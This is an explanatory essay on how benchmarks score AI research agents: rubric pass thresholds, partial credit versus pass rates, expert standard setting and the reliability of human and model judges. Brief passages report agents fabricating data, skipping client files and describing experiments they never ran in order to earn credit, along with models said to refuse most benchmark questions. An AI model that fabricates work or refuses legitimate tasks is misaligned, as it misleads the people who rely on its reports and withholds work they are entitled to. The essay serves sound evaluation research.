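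These totals apply only to the rubric as printed. Liu and colleagues note in an appendix that the paper omits the criteria for the other four targets' figures. If each of those targets carried six extra points, as F3 does, the full rubric would have 100. An answer that covered every target and its figures but recommended no treatment would then pass with 75, and the answer with both drugs but no target points would fail with 55. The answer with only the NECTIN4 drug would fail under either version, with 53 points if it reported that target's figures.

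### What a threshold does to the pass rate

A threshold can turn a small improvement in an agent's work into a large change in its pass rate, or conceal the improvement altogether. Suppose that a rubric has 25 criteria of equal weight, about as many as an average LifeSciBench task, and that an agent has the same chance p of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance of meeting at least k of them is

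P = Σ C(25, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 25,

where C(25, j) is the number of ways to choose j criteria out of 25. A 70% rule requires 18 criteria, because 17 would be only 68%.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Pass rate, 70% rule (18 of 25) | Pass rate, 95% rule (24 of 25) | Pass rate, all 25 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 31% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 75% | 73% | 0.7% | 0.08% |
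| 85% | 97% | 9% | 2% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 27% | 7% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 64% | 28% |

When the agent's average rises from 65% to 75%, its pass rate under the 70% rule more than doubles. An increase from 85% to 95% barely changes that pass rate, which is already near 100%, but raises the share of flawless answers from 2% to 28%. The 70% rule alone would therefore show a large improvement in the first case and almost none in the second, even though the average rose ten points each time. To have an even chance of meeting all 25 criteria, the agent would need to meet each one about 97% of the time.

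The number of criteria also affects how strict a pass threshold is. With three equal criteria, a 70% rule requires meeting all three, because two out of three is 67%. Rubrics in the benchmark by Waters and colleagues average 2.6 criteria, so the same percentage can mean something quite different there than in LifeSciBench.

In practice, scores on different criteria are correlated, because some tasks are harder than others and one early mistake can make an agent lose many later points. If it mistakes healthy tissue for a tumor, its figures for the targets will be wrong too. Among the consultants' five ratings, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and the highest was between accurate data and correctly executed calculations.

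This correlation means that models meet every check on a task far more often than the table suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 58.2% of the consulting benchmark's checks on average, with about 15 checks per task. If the checks were independent, it would have met all of them on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 14.3%. Asthana and colleagues say the chance of meeting every check falls exponentially with the number of checks, which would be true only if the checks were independent.

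Correlation also changes how the pass rate responds to improvement. Suppose an agent meets 95% of the criteria on half of its tasks and 35% on the other half, which gives the same 65% average as the table's top row. It passes nearly all of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, so its pass rate under the 70% rule is about 50%, compared with 31% if the criteria were independent. It also meets all 25 criteria on about 14% of tasks, rather than 0.002%. If it then improves from 35% to 55% on the harder tasks, its average rises to 75%, but its pass rate reaches only 53%, compared with 73% for independent criteria. The pass rate therefore depends on both the number of failures and how they cluster, which readers can see if designers publish results for each criterion and task.

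### Where a pass mark should come from

Liu and colleagues give no reason for choosing 70% as the pass threshold. Wang and colleagues calibrated the FrontierScience problems so that 7 or 8 points would amount to a successful solution, but they do not report checking whether a scientist would accept a 7-point answer and reject a 6.5-point one.

Some AI researchers have borrowed the familiar 70% pass mark from professional exams. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) treats 70% on one organization's certification exams as the level of a minimally qualified human. Another organization whose exams appear in the study has no fixed mark, because it adjusts the threshold to the difficulty of each version. A 70% mark is meaningful on an exam whose questions and candidates the examiners know well, but it doesn't have the same meaning on a new set of tasks.

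*Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods used in medical education, cites the testing scholar Michael Kane's distinction between a standard and a passing score. The standard is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and the passing score is the number of points meant to represent it. Examiners are supposed to set the standard first and then find the score that matches it. LifeSciBench states a passing score but doesn't describe the performance it should represent.

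The Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, is a widely used way to set a pass mark. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone just good enough to pass. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes how each expert estimates the probability that this candidate will answer a given question correctly. Experts who find that difficult can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get it right. The average of the experts' estimates is the pass mark for the question, and the sum of these averages is the pass mark for the exam.

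The method also works for practical tasks. In *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, doctors used it to set a minimum score for a hospital procedure. When experts' estimates differed by more than 30%, they had to justify them until they reached agreement.

For a rubric, the pass mark is Σwᵢqᵢ, where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i and qᵢ is the panel's average estimate of how often a barely competent professional would meet it. Suppose a panel judges that a barely competent purchasing analyst would get the five-year cost of the glucose meters right 80% of the time, report the measured accuracy 70% of the time, notice the lapsing licence 90% of the time, justify the recommendation 90% of the time and keep to two pages 60% of the time. The pass mark is then 2.4 + 1.4 + 2.7 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 8 points out of 10. The memo that missed only the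 licence scored 7 points, which is a pass under the 70% rule but a fail under this one. The method sets only the number of points needed, so designers who consider the licence essential still need a gate.

Each task would get its own pass mark, set higher where a competent professional should find the criteria easy. For LifeSciBench, a panel of five would make about 95,000 estimates in total. At a minute each, these would take roughly 1,600 hours, less than a tenth of the time the benchmark probably took to build.

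Pass marks set by experts can be far from the conventional ones. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020), 16 nursing professors set pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8 for two versions of a Korean licensing exam, whereas the traditional pass mark was 60% of the total.

That does not prove 60% was wrong. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* reports that the Angoff method is used in tests for foreign doctors who want to practice in Britain and in the first part of the US medical licensing exam. It also says assessors may have very different ideas of a borderline candidate. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* objects that nobody can really estimate the probabilities the method asks for, and describes setting a pass mark as more a policy decision than a mathematical technique.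 *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* says there is no "gold standard", and that the result depends on the method and the panel. Still, a panel has to state what it means by good enough and produce estimates that others can dispute.

It is also harder to imagine a borderline candidate when the candidates are research agents. A borderline human who can calculate a five-year cost can usually also keep to a two-page limit, but an agent may have a much more unusual mix of strengths. The contrasting-groups method avoids this difficulty because it starts from real work. Experts first sort finished deliverables into acceptable and unacceptable without seeing their scores, and the designers then find the score that best separates the two groups.

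A single pass rate cannot serve people who check an agent's reports and people who use them unchecked equally well. Suppose scientists would use 40 of 100 reports and reject the other 60. With a pass mark of 70%, 36 usable reports and 18 unusable ones pass. With a mark of 85%, 24 usable and 3 unusable reports pass. A laboratory that will act on the reports unchecked would want the higher mark, because one in nine passing reports is unusable instead of one in three. A scientist who will check every report might prefer the lower mark, which discards only 4 usable reports instead of 16.

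Some benchmarks tie their marks to use more closely than LifeSciBench does. K-Bench's mark of 8 is one example, although a judge has to imagine the scientist's decision. In the consulting benchmark, former consultants rate the reports and give the top format rating to those that are ready to use as they stand. Maloo asks whether a non-specialist who relied on the response would be misled, and calibrates each KWBench rubric against imagined answers. A B+ answer should meet every mandatory criterion and three or four of the five good-to-have ones, while a C answer should fail one or two mandatory criteria. These imagined answers resemble the Angoff method's borderline candidate, but KWBench has no panel. Three language models draft the criteria, and Maloo makes the final selection.

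A more direct test is to compare a rubric's verdicts with experts' own decisions. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, did this with scientists who had read papers written by agents. The rubric verdicts matched the scientists' on all 41 judgments of whether a paper had pursued its assigned research direction. On scientific quality and impact they matched only 68.7% of the time, with wide margins of error, and the rubrics missed the most in the papers that drew the most criticism. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story, a fault that is hard to write as a rubric criterion.

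## How far partial credit and pass rates diverge

An agent's average score and pass rate come from the same grades but can differ by more than 20 percentage points. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published both numbers for the five models they tested on LifeSciBench, where an answer needed 70% of a task's points to pass.

| Model | Average score | Pass rate | Average score of failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
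| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% | 34–51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% | 35–46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% | 37–46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% | 34–42% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% | 31–35% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because every passing answer scored between 70% and 100%. If GPT-Rosalind's passing answers were all perfect, they contributed 36.1 points to its average of 57.6, and the failed answers averaged 34%. If the passing answers all scored exactly 70%, the failed ones averaged 51%. Either way, the average failed answer scored well below the pass mark. The 57.6% average therefore doesn't mean GPT-Rosalind completes a little over half of every task.

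Partial credit and pass rates rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ in size. The average score of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized model for life-science research, is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, while its pass rate is 40% higher. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) uses the pass rates to describe this progress and calls them "exact", although an answer can miss 30% of the points and still pass.

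The models attempted each task more than once. On 579 of the 750 tasks, or 77%, at least one model passed at least once, though on 93 of these only one model ever did. No attempt passed on the other 171 tasks, some of which may have faulty rubrics, but it is hard to say how many. The 77% is more than twice GPT-Rosalind's pass rate, partly because models often fail tasks that they sometimes pass, and partly because they are good at different things. Gemini, for example, came third overall but had the highest score on 214 tasks. A laboratory could benefit from this variation only if someone there could tell which of several answers was good.

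### Points without a pass

On each of 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind had an average score of at least 50% but a pass rate below 20%. Those tasks added at least 7.3 points to its overall average and less than 3 points to its overall pass rate, so they account for at least a fifth of the gap between the two. Liu and colleagues suggest explanations such as missing a required constraint, using the wrong evidence or leaving a calculation incomplete, but they don't count how often each one applies. Some of these answers may have been only a few points short of passing. In the tissue-analysis task, for example, naming three more targets could turn a fail into a pass.

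Two kinds of work can also have nearly the same average score but different pass rates. GPT-Rosalind averaged 71.2% on "translation" tasks, which connect laboratory evidence to the treatment of patients, and passed 57.7% of them. On scientific communication tasks, it averaged 71.8% and passed 71.1%. The benchmark had only nine communication tasks, so the difference in pass rates may be due to chance.

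Pass rates were much lower on tasks that came with files or links. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or links, while GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%. GPT-Rosalind's lead was 15 points when all the evidence was in the prompt and only 6 when some of it was elsewhere. Liu and colleagues plausibly conclude that using files is a major bottleneck. They saw the problem most often when a model had to extract information from large files or complex figures. But the tasks with files may also have been harder in other ways. Giving a model the same task with the relevant facts already extracted would be a better test.

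Tasks that required an exact output had the lowest pass rates. GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of the tasks with a numerical answer and 24.0% of those that required a biological sequence or chemical structure, though it met 46.9% of the criteria about sequences and structures. OpenAI notes that grading may be stricter on such tasks because a small calculation or formatting error can put an answer below the pass mark, but also that many of these outputs must be exact to be useful. For instance, a researcher editing a gene with CRISPR needs a DNA template without errors.

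### Newer models, with one number each

OpenAI has since published LifeSciBench scores for newer models, but only one for each. In July 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave 59.9% for the flagship Sol, 56% for the cheaper Terra and 51.2% for the cheapest, Luna. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 60.3% for that model.

Neither table specifies whether these are average scores or pass rates. They are almost certainly averages, because the July table lists GPT-5.5 at 50.4%, close to its June average of 51.9% and almost double its pass rate of 25.7%. The right comparison for Astra's 60.3% is therefore GPT-Rosalind's average of 57.6%, which makes the improvement less than three points. Comparing it with GPT-Rosalind's widely quoted pass rate of 36.1% would wrongly suggest a gain of 24 points in three months. Even the smaller gain is approximate, because the benchmark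 is named "LifeSciBench Gold v1" in a footnote to the Astra results and may not contain exactly the same tasks.

The table has no scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable models because they refuse most of the questions, according to the same footnote. The 60.3% may no longer be the highest score, since OpenAI released a stronger model in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Astra's average score alone doesn't determine its pass rate. Based on the June results, about 40% is a reasonable guess, but only if Astra's failures are spread across the tasks in much the same way as those of the older GPT-Rosalind.

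### Seventy consulting tasks with traps

On the consulting benchmark by Asthana and colleagues, published in May 2026, the two measures disagree about whether there is any difference between the agents. It has 70 tasks, each with two to four files from an imaginary client:

- 18 tasks bury the evidence in files that are mostly irrelevant.
- 18 prescribe a complicated format for the report.
- 13 restrict which sources the agent may use.
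- 13 leave out quantities that the agent has to realize it needs.
- 8 depend on figures where a single mistake ruins the whole answer.

Many of the tasks contain traps that imitate ordinary human errors, such as tables in different units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. In one task, a telecom company wants to know how its call center compares with the best in the industry. Its calls take 6.8 minutes on average, and a presentation among the files gives 5.5 minutes for the top quarter of companies. A footnote in an appendix corrects this to 6.2 minutes, because the headline figure leaves out training, coaching and complex calls. The gap is therefore 0.6 minutes, not the 1.3 the presentation implies. Asthana and colleagues expected a careless agent to accept the 5.5 minutes and recommend something generic, such as hiring more staff. Such an agent could still earn credit for reporting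 the client's other gaps, which need no correction.

Each report was graded on about 15 yes-or-no checks and on a former consultant's ratings, from 0 to 3, for accurate data, sound analysis, relevance, correct execution and format. The combined score weights the checks and the ratings equally. To be acceptable, a report had to meet at least 80% of the checks and average at least 2.5 on the ratings, with no zeros. A report rated 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 would fail, with an average of 2.4. Five whole-number ratings can't average exactly 2.5, so the lowest passing average is 2.6 and the lowest combined score for an acceptable report is 83.3.

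The three agents were OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the deep-research version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with web search. All three companies have since released stronger models.

| | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average combined score (0–100) | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Average share of checks met | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Average expert rating (0–3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
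| Reports with at least one zero | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Tasks with the best combined score, ties shared | 24.8 | 26.3 | 18.8 |
| Acceptable reports | 11 (15.7%) | 9 (12.9%) | 9 (12.9%) |

A few passages in the paper put Claude first and o3 last, but the results tables consistently support the order shown here.

In the combined score, o3 leads Claude by 22.9 points, but in the last row it leads by only two reports, a difference that could easily be chance. About half of the 22.9-point lead comes from the gate, which sets the combined score to zero if any rating is 0. The gate did not affect acceptance, because all 57 reports with a zero rating also failed one of the other two conditions.

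The experts' ratings mattered much more. Of the 210 reports, 59 met at least 80% of the checks, but only 29 of those were acceptable. Another 13 had no rating below 2 but averaged less than 2.5. Using only the checks, with the same 80% mark, would have roughly doubled the number of passes, a larger effect than any difference between the agents.

Claude and Gemini each produced nine acceptable reports, never on the same task. At least one of the three agents produced an acceptable report on 25 of the 70 tasks. A client who ordered all three reports and could recognize a good one would have had a usable report on 36% of the tasks, compared with 16% from o3 alone.

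### Failures come in clusters

Gemini met every check on 10 of the 70 tasks (14.3%), far more than it would have if the checks were independent, as the threshold arithmetic showed. On the other 60 tasks, it met about 51% of the checks on average.

Asthana and colleagues also compare their results with APEX-Agents, another benchmark of professional work, which allows a second test of their remark that a perfect report becomes exponentially less likely as checks are added. APEX-Agents has only about four criteria per task. Its best average score was 53.9%, and its best rate of meeting every criterion was 24.0%. If the criteria were independent, a 53.9% average would give a perfect result on about 8% of tasks, nearly 300 times the rate that the same assumption gives for Gemini on the consulting benchmark. The actual rates, 24.0% and 14.3%, differ by a factor of less than two. The benchmarks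 have different tasks and graders, so this isn't a clean experiment, but so small a difference is very hard to reconcile with an exponential fall. More checks do make a perfect report less likely, but by much less than the remark implies.

The consultants' comments help explain why failures cluster. According to a language model that sorted the comments, Claude failed to read the files in 27 of its reports and made up data in 48. An agent that never opened the client's spreadsheet will fail nearly every check that depends on it. Gemini had more technical failures than the other agents, including timeouts and a mistake, repeated in several reports, in the code for producing Word documents. In 37 of o3's reports, one wrong calculation made later ones wrong. These counts are rough, because a simpler program that searched the comments for set phrases often disagreed with the language model.

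### Complete experiments

The most extreme divergence comes from an older benchmark. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took 461 experiments from 51 papers presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. An agent received the research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant parts removed. It had 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. EXP-Bench is only partly expert-graded. The standard came from the published papers, but software extracted most of the criteria, people reviewed them lightly, and OpenAI's o3-mini did the grading.

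The best scores on single aspects of an experiment were between 20% and 35%. Agents using o3-mini met 18.4% of the design criteria, 20.3% of the coding criteria and 21.0% of the conclusion criteria. They got all three aspects completely right on 1.4% of tasks. When the code also had to run, they succeeded on 0.5%, about two of the 420 experiments that Kon and colleagues checked this way. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet met more of the coding criteria (35.0%) but completed only about one experiment out of 235.

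Even when an agent's code ran, it often did not carry out the experiment correctly. The o3-mini agents' code ran 15.0% of the time, but it both ran and did what the experiment required only 2.9% of the time. Kon and colleagues also added the conditions one at a time. The average score across all agents was 20.6% when they checked only for cheating, such as opening the original paper or inventing data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, to 0.4% when the code also had to be complete, and to 0.2% when it also had to run.

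These agents are far behind current ones, so the 0.5% figure isn't evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. The results still help compare pass rates with partial credit, because they show what happens to a pass rate when almost every attempt fails.

### The case for partial credit

Five of the seven combinations of agent and model in EXP-Bench completed no experiments. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku tied on that measure, although DeepSeek R1 met 10.0% of the coding criteria and Claude 3.5 Haiku met 26.2% with the same agent software. Kon and colleagues had to use the scores for conclusions to break the ties. They argue for reporting scores on individual aspects because an agent can improve a great deal before it completes an experiment.

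Partial credit has less of an advantage in telling agents apart when they pass a fair share of a large number of tasks. On LifeSciBench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 0.4 points apart on the average score and 2.1 on the pass rate, so the pass rate separates them at least as well.

Critics of partial credit can also point out that it rewards a model for failing less badly. On the consulting benchmark, o3 had a higher average than Gemini, though Gemini produced the best report on slightly more tasks. Asthana and colleagues attribute o3's lead to fewer catastrophic failures rather than to better work at its best. That difference may matter to someone who plans to repair every report, but a client who throws away anything unacceptable has less reason to care whether a rejected report earned 50 points or none.

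Another argument for partial credit is that it shows steady progress where a pass rate seems to jump. Researchers had reported that language models seemed to acquire certain abilities, such as arithmetic with long numbers, abruptly once they reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this abruptness often came from the scoring, which in arithmetic gave credit only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As p goes from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic by how close each answer came, the improvement with size looked much smoother.

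The LifeSciBench results show a mild form of this effect. If each task had 25 equal and independent criteria, raising the average score from Grok 4.3's 39.9% to GPT-Rosalind's 57.6% would raise the pass rate from about 0.1% to 10%, roughly ninetyfold. The actual pass rates were 13.0% and 36.1%, less than a threefold increase. Some tasks are much easier than others, so models pass those first and the pass rate climbs gradually. The warning about sudden leaps therefore applies mainly to benchmarks whose tasks are about equally hard, or whose pass rule is so strict that models fail nearly every task.

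A jump in the pass rate can also reflect a real gain for the user. If an agent designs DNA templates, a laboratory gains little when the number of mistakes in each template falls from five to two, but a lot when it falls to zero. Partial credit is still useful as an early warning, because the pass rate would not change until the templates started to work.

Partial credit can also show why agents fail, but only if the grades on individual criteria are published, since an average of 57.6% gives no more information about causes than a pass rate of 36.1%. When Liu and colleagues broke the scores down by type of criterion, they found that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by 8.6 points on explaining mechanisms and 7.9 on designing experiments, but by only 0.1 on constructing things like sequences. Asthana and colleagues found that Claude was the best of the three agents at working out missing quantities,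 with an average of 65.0, and by far the worst at following a prescribed format, with 12.8.

### The case for pass rates

The main reason to report a pass rate is that much professional work is useful only when all the essential parts are right. In a consulting task about a packaging company's freight costs, a mistake in a single revenue figure would lead the company to commit about €4.5 billion on a false basis, according to Asthana and colleagues. A report with that mistake could still earn most of the points if the rest of it were excellent.

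Partial credit can also reward work that an agent only appears to have done. Kon and colleagues found that some of their agents often wrote a plausible account of an experiment without running it, and earned high scores for design and coding. Agents could also earn credit for a conclusion without a valid experiment behind it. Requiring a sound design as well as a correct conclusion removed much of this undeserved credit and made the scores less variable.

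These are strong reasons to require several things at once, but they support a particular pass rate only if its rule matches what users need. The consulting benchmark comes fairly close, because former consultants judged whether each report was good enough to deliver. LifeSciBench's 70% threshold is harder to defend, because it passes some answers with a serious mistake and fails others that a scientist could use after a minor correction. Any pass rule also discards information. Under LifeSciBench's, an answer with 69% of the points counts the same as a blank page.

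OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in genetics and quantitative biology, doesn't use rubrics. Its designers generated the data themselves, so they know the right answers and software can check an agent's results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, this avoids the effects that wordiness and the choice of grading model have on rubric scores. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.5. On LifeSciBench, the same two models scored 59.9% and 50.4%. The newer model's score was more than twice the older one's on GeneBench-Pro but only about a fifth higher on LifeSciBench, so the apparent pace of progress depends on the benchmark. The scoring explains only part of this difference, because the tasks differ too.

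Grading against a fixed answer is more objective, but a pass rate still discards information. *GeneBench-Pro* reports that models often complete substantial parts of the analysis, and describes a consistent gap between "noticing and acting". For a biologist who is checking the analysis anyway, a problem the agent noticed but did not act on may be the most useful part of the report, yet it adds nothing to the pass rate.

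Asthana and colleagues recommend the combined score for research and the acceptance rate for deciding whether an agent is ready for use. This advice suits an employer who wants finished reports, provided the acceptance rule is sound. It is less suitable for one who wants drafts, because two reports with the same score can need very different amounts of repair. In the call-center task, an analyst who knows about the footnote can quickly correct the 5.5-minute figure, but may have to start again if the agent never opened the client's files.

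## How reliable the grades are

The scores and pass rates reported so far depend on every grade being correct. But two experts may disagree about the same report, a model judge may misread a criterion, or the answer key may be wrong. Even with perfect grading, an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and a small set of tasks may happen to suit it.

### Agreement between human graders

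The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of deliverables that two experts grade the same, but this can be high even when they often disagree about which deliverables are acceptable. Suppose two consultants read the same 100 reports and each finds 15 acceptable. They both accept 8 and both reject 78, so they agree on 86%. But two people who each picked 15 reports at random would agree on about 74.5% (0.15² + 0.85²), mostly by rejecting the same ones.

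Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of matching grades and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For the two consultants, κ = (0.86 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.45. This low figure fits the practical problem, since one consultant would hold back 7 of the 15 reports that the other would send to a client.

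Kappa also depends on how common passes are. If each consultant had accepted 50 reports, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. This makes it hard to compare kappas from a benchmark that agents rarely pass and an easier one, unless the designers also publish the counts.

Kappa requires two grades given independently. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks, had two experts score each sampled response separately, and calculated agreement from those scores before the experts settled their differences. In the consulting benchmark, the second consultant instead checked the grade the first had given. A consultant who would have given a report a 1 may accept a 2 because it looks defensible. This kind of check catches mistakes, but it can't show how much the ratings depend on who gave them.

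### How well model judges match people

Scale AI, a company that sells training and evaluation data, published ResearchRubrics with several universities in November 2025. Sharma and colleagues, who built it, had people write every criterion from scratch because they too worried that an expert who only reviews a language model's draft might be swayed by it. One expert drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second sent them back until satisfied, and a third made final changes. The 101 prompts have 2,593 criteria in total, with 20 to 43 per prompt.

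One prompt is about whether social media has done society more good than harm. Under its rubric, an answer earns five points for covering at least five areas of society and three for mentioning a policy response, and loses four for making sweeping claims about mental health without citations. Weights range from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, count as mandatory, but an answer that fails one loses only that criterion's points.

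The judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and a partial mark earned half the points. Sharma and colleagues also calculated stricter scores that count partial marks as failures.

| Agent (November 2025) | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

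Sharma and colleagues checked three AI judges, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by comparing their marks with those of nine people who graded the agents' 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible mark. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the judge's uses of a mark that match the human's, and recall is the share of the human's uses that the judge matches.

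With two levels, macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76. Sharma and colleagues are generous in calling this substantial agreement, since a judge that assigned marks at random, but in the same proportions as the humans, would score about 0.5. When judge and human mark the same share of criteria as satisfied, a macro F1 of F equals a kappa of 2F − 1, so these results correspond to kappas of roughly 0.43 to 0.52. That is moderate agreement on the scale researchers commonly use for kappa, and about the same as the agreement between the two consultants.

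Some of the disagreement may come from vague criteria rather than bad judges. Measuring how often annotators agree with each other would help separate the two causes. Sharma and colleagues mention a gap of at least 12 to 17 points between their judges and the best human agreement, but they don't report how often their own annotators agreed.

The wording of the criteria made more difference than the choice of judge. Short examples in brackets raised agreement by one to three points under two-level marking. When a language model expanded each criterion to around 100 words, macro F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than random marking. The model had instructions to add any missing information, so a report that satisfied the original criterion could easily fail the longer one. The judges may have been quite consistent in applying a stricter test than the human graders used.

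Under two-level marking, mandatory criteria accounted for 38% to 42% of the mismatches, which Sharma and colleagues find reassuring. Whether it is reassuring depends on what share of all the criteria are mandatory. If fewer than 38% are, judges do worse on the mandatory criteria than on the optional ones.

### Two levels or three

With three levels, macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more discriminating. Judges seem to agree less with people when a middle mark is available, but part of the drop arises because random marking also scores lower with three levels, at about 0.33. Rescaled so that random marking is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the results are 0.29 to 0.35 with three levels and 0.43 to 0.52 with two. Macro F1 also counts confusing "partially" with "fully" the same as confusing "not"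 with "fully", although the first mistake changes the score by half as many points.

Merging the lower two levels can raise a flawed report's score, because a fault that applies partially then counts as no fault. Suppose a report on social media covers five areas, mentions no policy response and makes a few uncited claims, so that the four-point fault applies partially. With three levels it earns 5 − 2 = 3 of 8 points, or 37.5%. With two levels it earns 5 of 8, or 62.5%. The two-level method is supposed to be stricter, and it did lower all three agents' averages by 6 to 8 points.

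LifeSciBench has a bigger gap in its evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a check in which independent experts graded a sample of answers with the same rubrics as the automated grader. They say they report the correlation between the scores, the average error and the agreement on passes and failures, but none of these figures appear in the main text or the appendices. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close GPT-Rosalind's 36.1% pass rate is to the rate human graders would have given.

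### Judging which research is worth doing

Checking that a report covers five areas of society is much easier than judging whether an experiment is worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the harder skill. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and stated how confident they were. *TASTE* kept only labels given with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a preferred one in each.

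Human researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time in August 2026. Since guessing would be right on half the pairs, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.54 and 0.20. The human figure applies to unusually clear cases. Experts would presumably agree less on proposals they felt unsure about, just as reviewers for scientific conferences often disagree about papers.

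The model's 60% is at the upper edge of what guessing would likely produce. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If 60% means 55 of the 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

This matters for rubrics that require a model judge to decide whether a hypothesis is important or a research direction is promising. An expert may have written the criterion, but applying it depends mostly on the judge's own expertise.

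An AI judge can also give plausible scores but rank the work wrongly. Suppose a human panel gives three proposals 6, 6.5 and 7, and a judge gives the same proposals 7, 6.5 and 6. The judge has the right average and is never more than a point off, but it has reversed the order, which is often what matters when comparing agents. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a study of proposals for 20 research questions, found that some AI judges came close to the human panel's average scores, but their rankings matched the panel's less closely than individual reviewers' rankings did.

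### Wrong answer keys

Tasks with a single correct answer avoid most of these disagreements, but the answer key may be wrong. Suppose an agent's answers match the key on 45 of 50 physics calculations, and physicists then recheck the other five and find that the key was wrong on four.

Correcting the answer key raises the agent's score from 90% to 98%. Wrong keys lower scores more as agents improve. If 6% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, an agent that solves 20% of the tasks loses about one percentage point, while an agent that solves 98% loses about six, which would make up three-quarters of its recorded failures.

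Rechecking only the answers marked wrong misses cases where an agent made the same mistake as the human expert and got credit for it. Mistakes in rubrics are harder to find than mistakes in calculations, because nobody can calculate whether a good report had to mention a particular drug.

### Errors near the pass mark

Small grading errors can change a pass rate a lot while hardly affecting the average score. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports, each graded on 25 equally weighted criteria, and a report needs 70% to pass. Forty reports pass, and 12 of those meet exactly 18 criteria, the minimum. If the judge wrongly rejects one criterion in each of those 12, their scores drop from 72% to 68% and they fail. The average score drops by about half a percentage point (12 × 4 / 100), while the pass rate drops from 40% to 28%.

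In that example, every error falls in the worst possible place. The next table is instead based on a judge that marks each criterion correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely on met and unmet criteria.

| Criteria actually met | True score | Average score from the judge | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 25 | 56% | 55% | 0.5% |
| 17 of 25 | 68% | 64% | 17% |
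| 18 of 25 | 72% | 68% | 35% |
| 22 of 25 | 88% | 80% | 95% |

The judge handles clear cases well, but it fails about two-thirds of the reports that only just deserve to pass. It also makes reports look more alike than they are, shrinking the true 32-point gap between the top and bottom rows to 26 points. Averaging over many tasks removes random scatter but not this shrinkage.

False passes distort a pass rate most when good work is rare. In one part of *EmbodiSafety*, the experts passed 49 responses and failed 51. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as judges, each passed three of the 51 responses that the experts had failed (5.9%). Three false passes matter little next to 49 real ones. But if an agent truly passed 3% of its tasks and a judge wrongly passed 5.9% of the rest, the recorded pass rate would be almost 9%, and about two-thirds of the passes would be false.

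If designers publish a judge's error rates, readers can correct for them. Let m be the recorded pass rate, f the share of bad deliverables that the judge passes and n the share of good ones it fails. The true pass rate is then

t = (m − f) / (1 − n − f).

In the example, n is zero, so t = (0.087 − 0.059) / (1 − 0.059), which gives the original 3%. The correction needs error rates from deliverables similar to the ones being graded, so the missing LifeSciBench figures would be useful.

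### Repeated attempts

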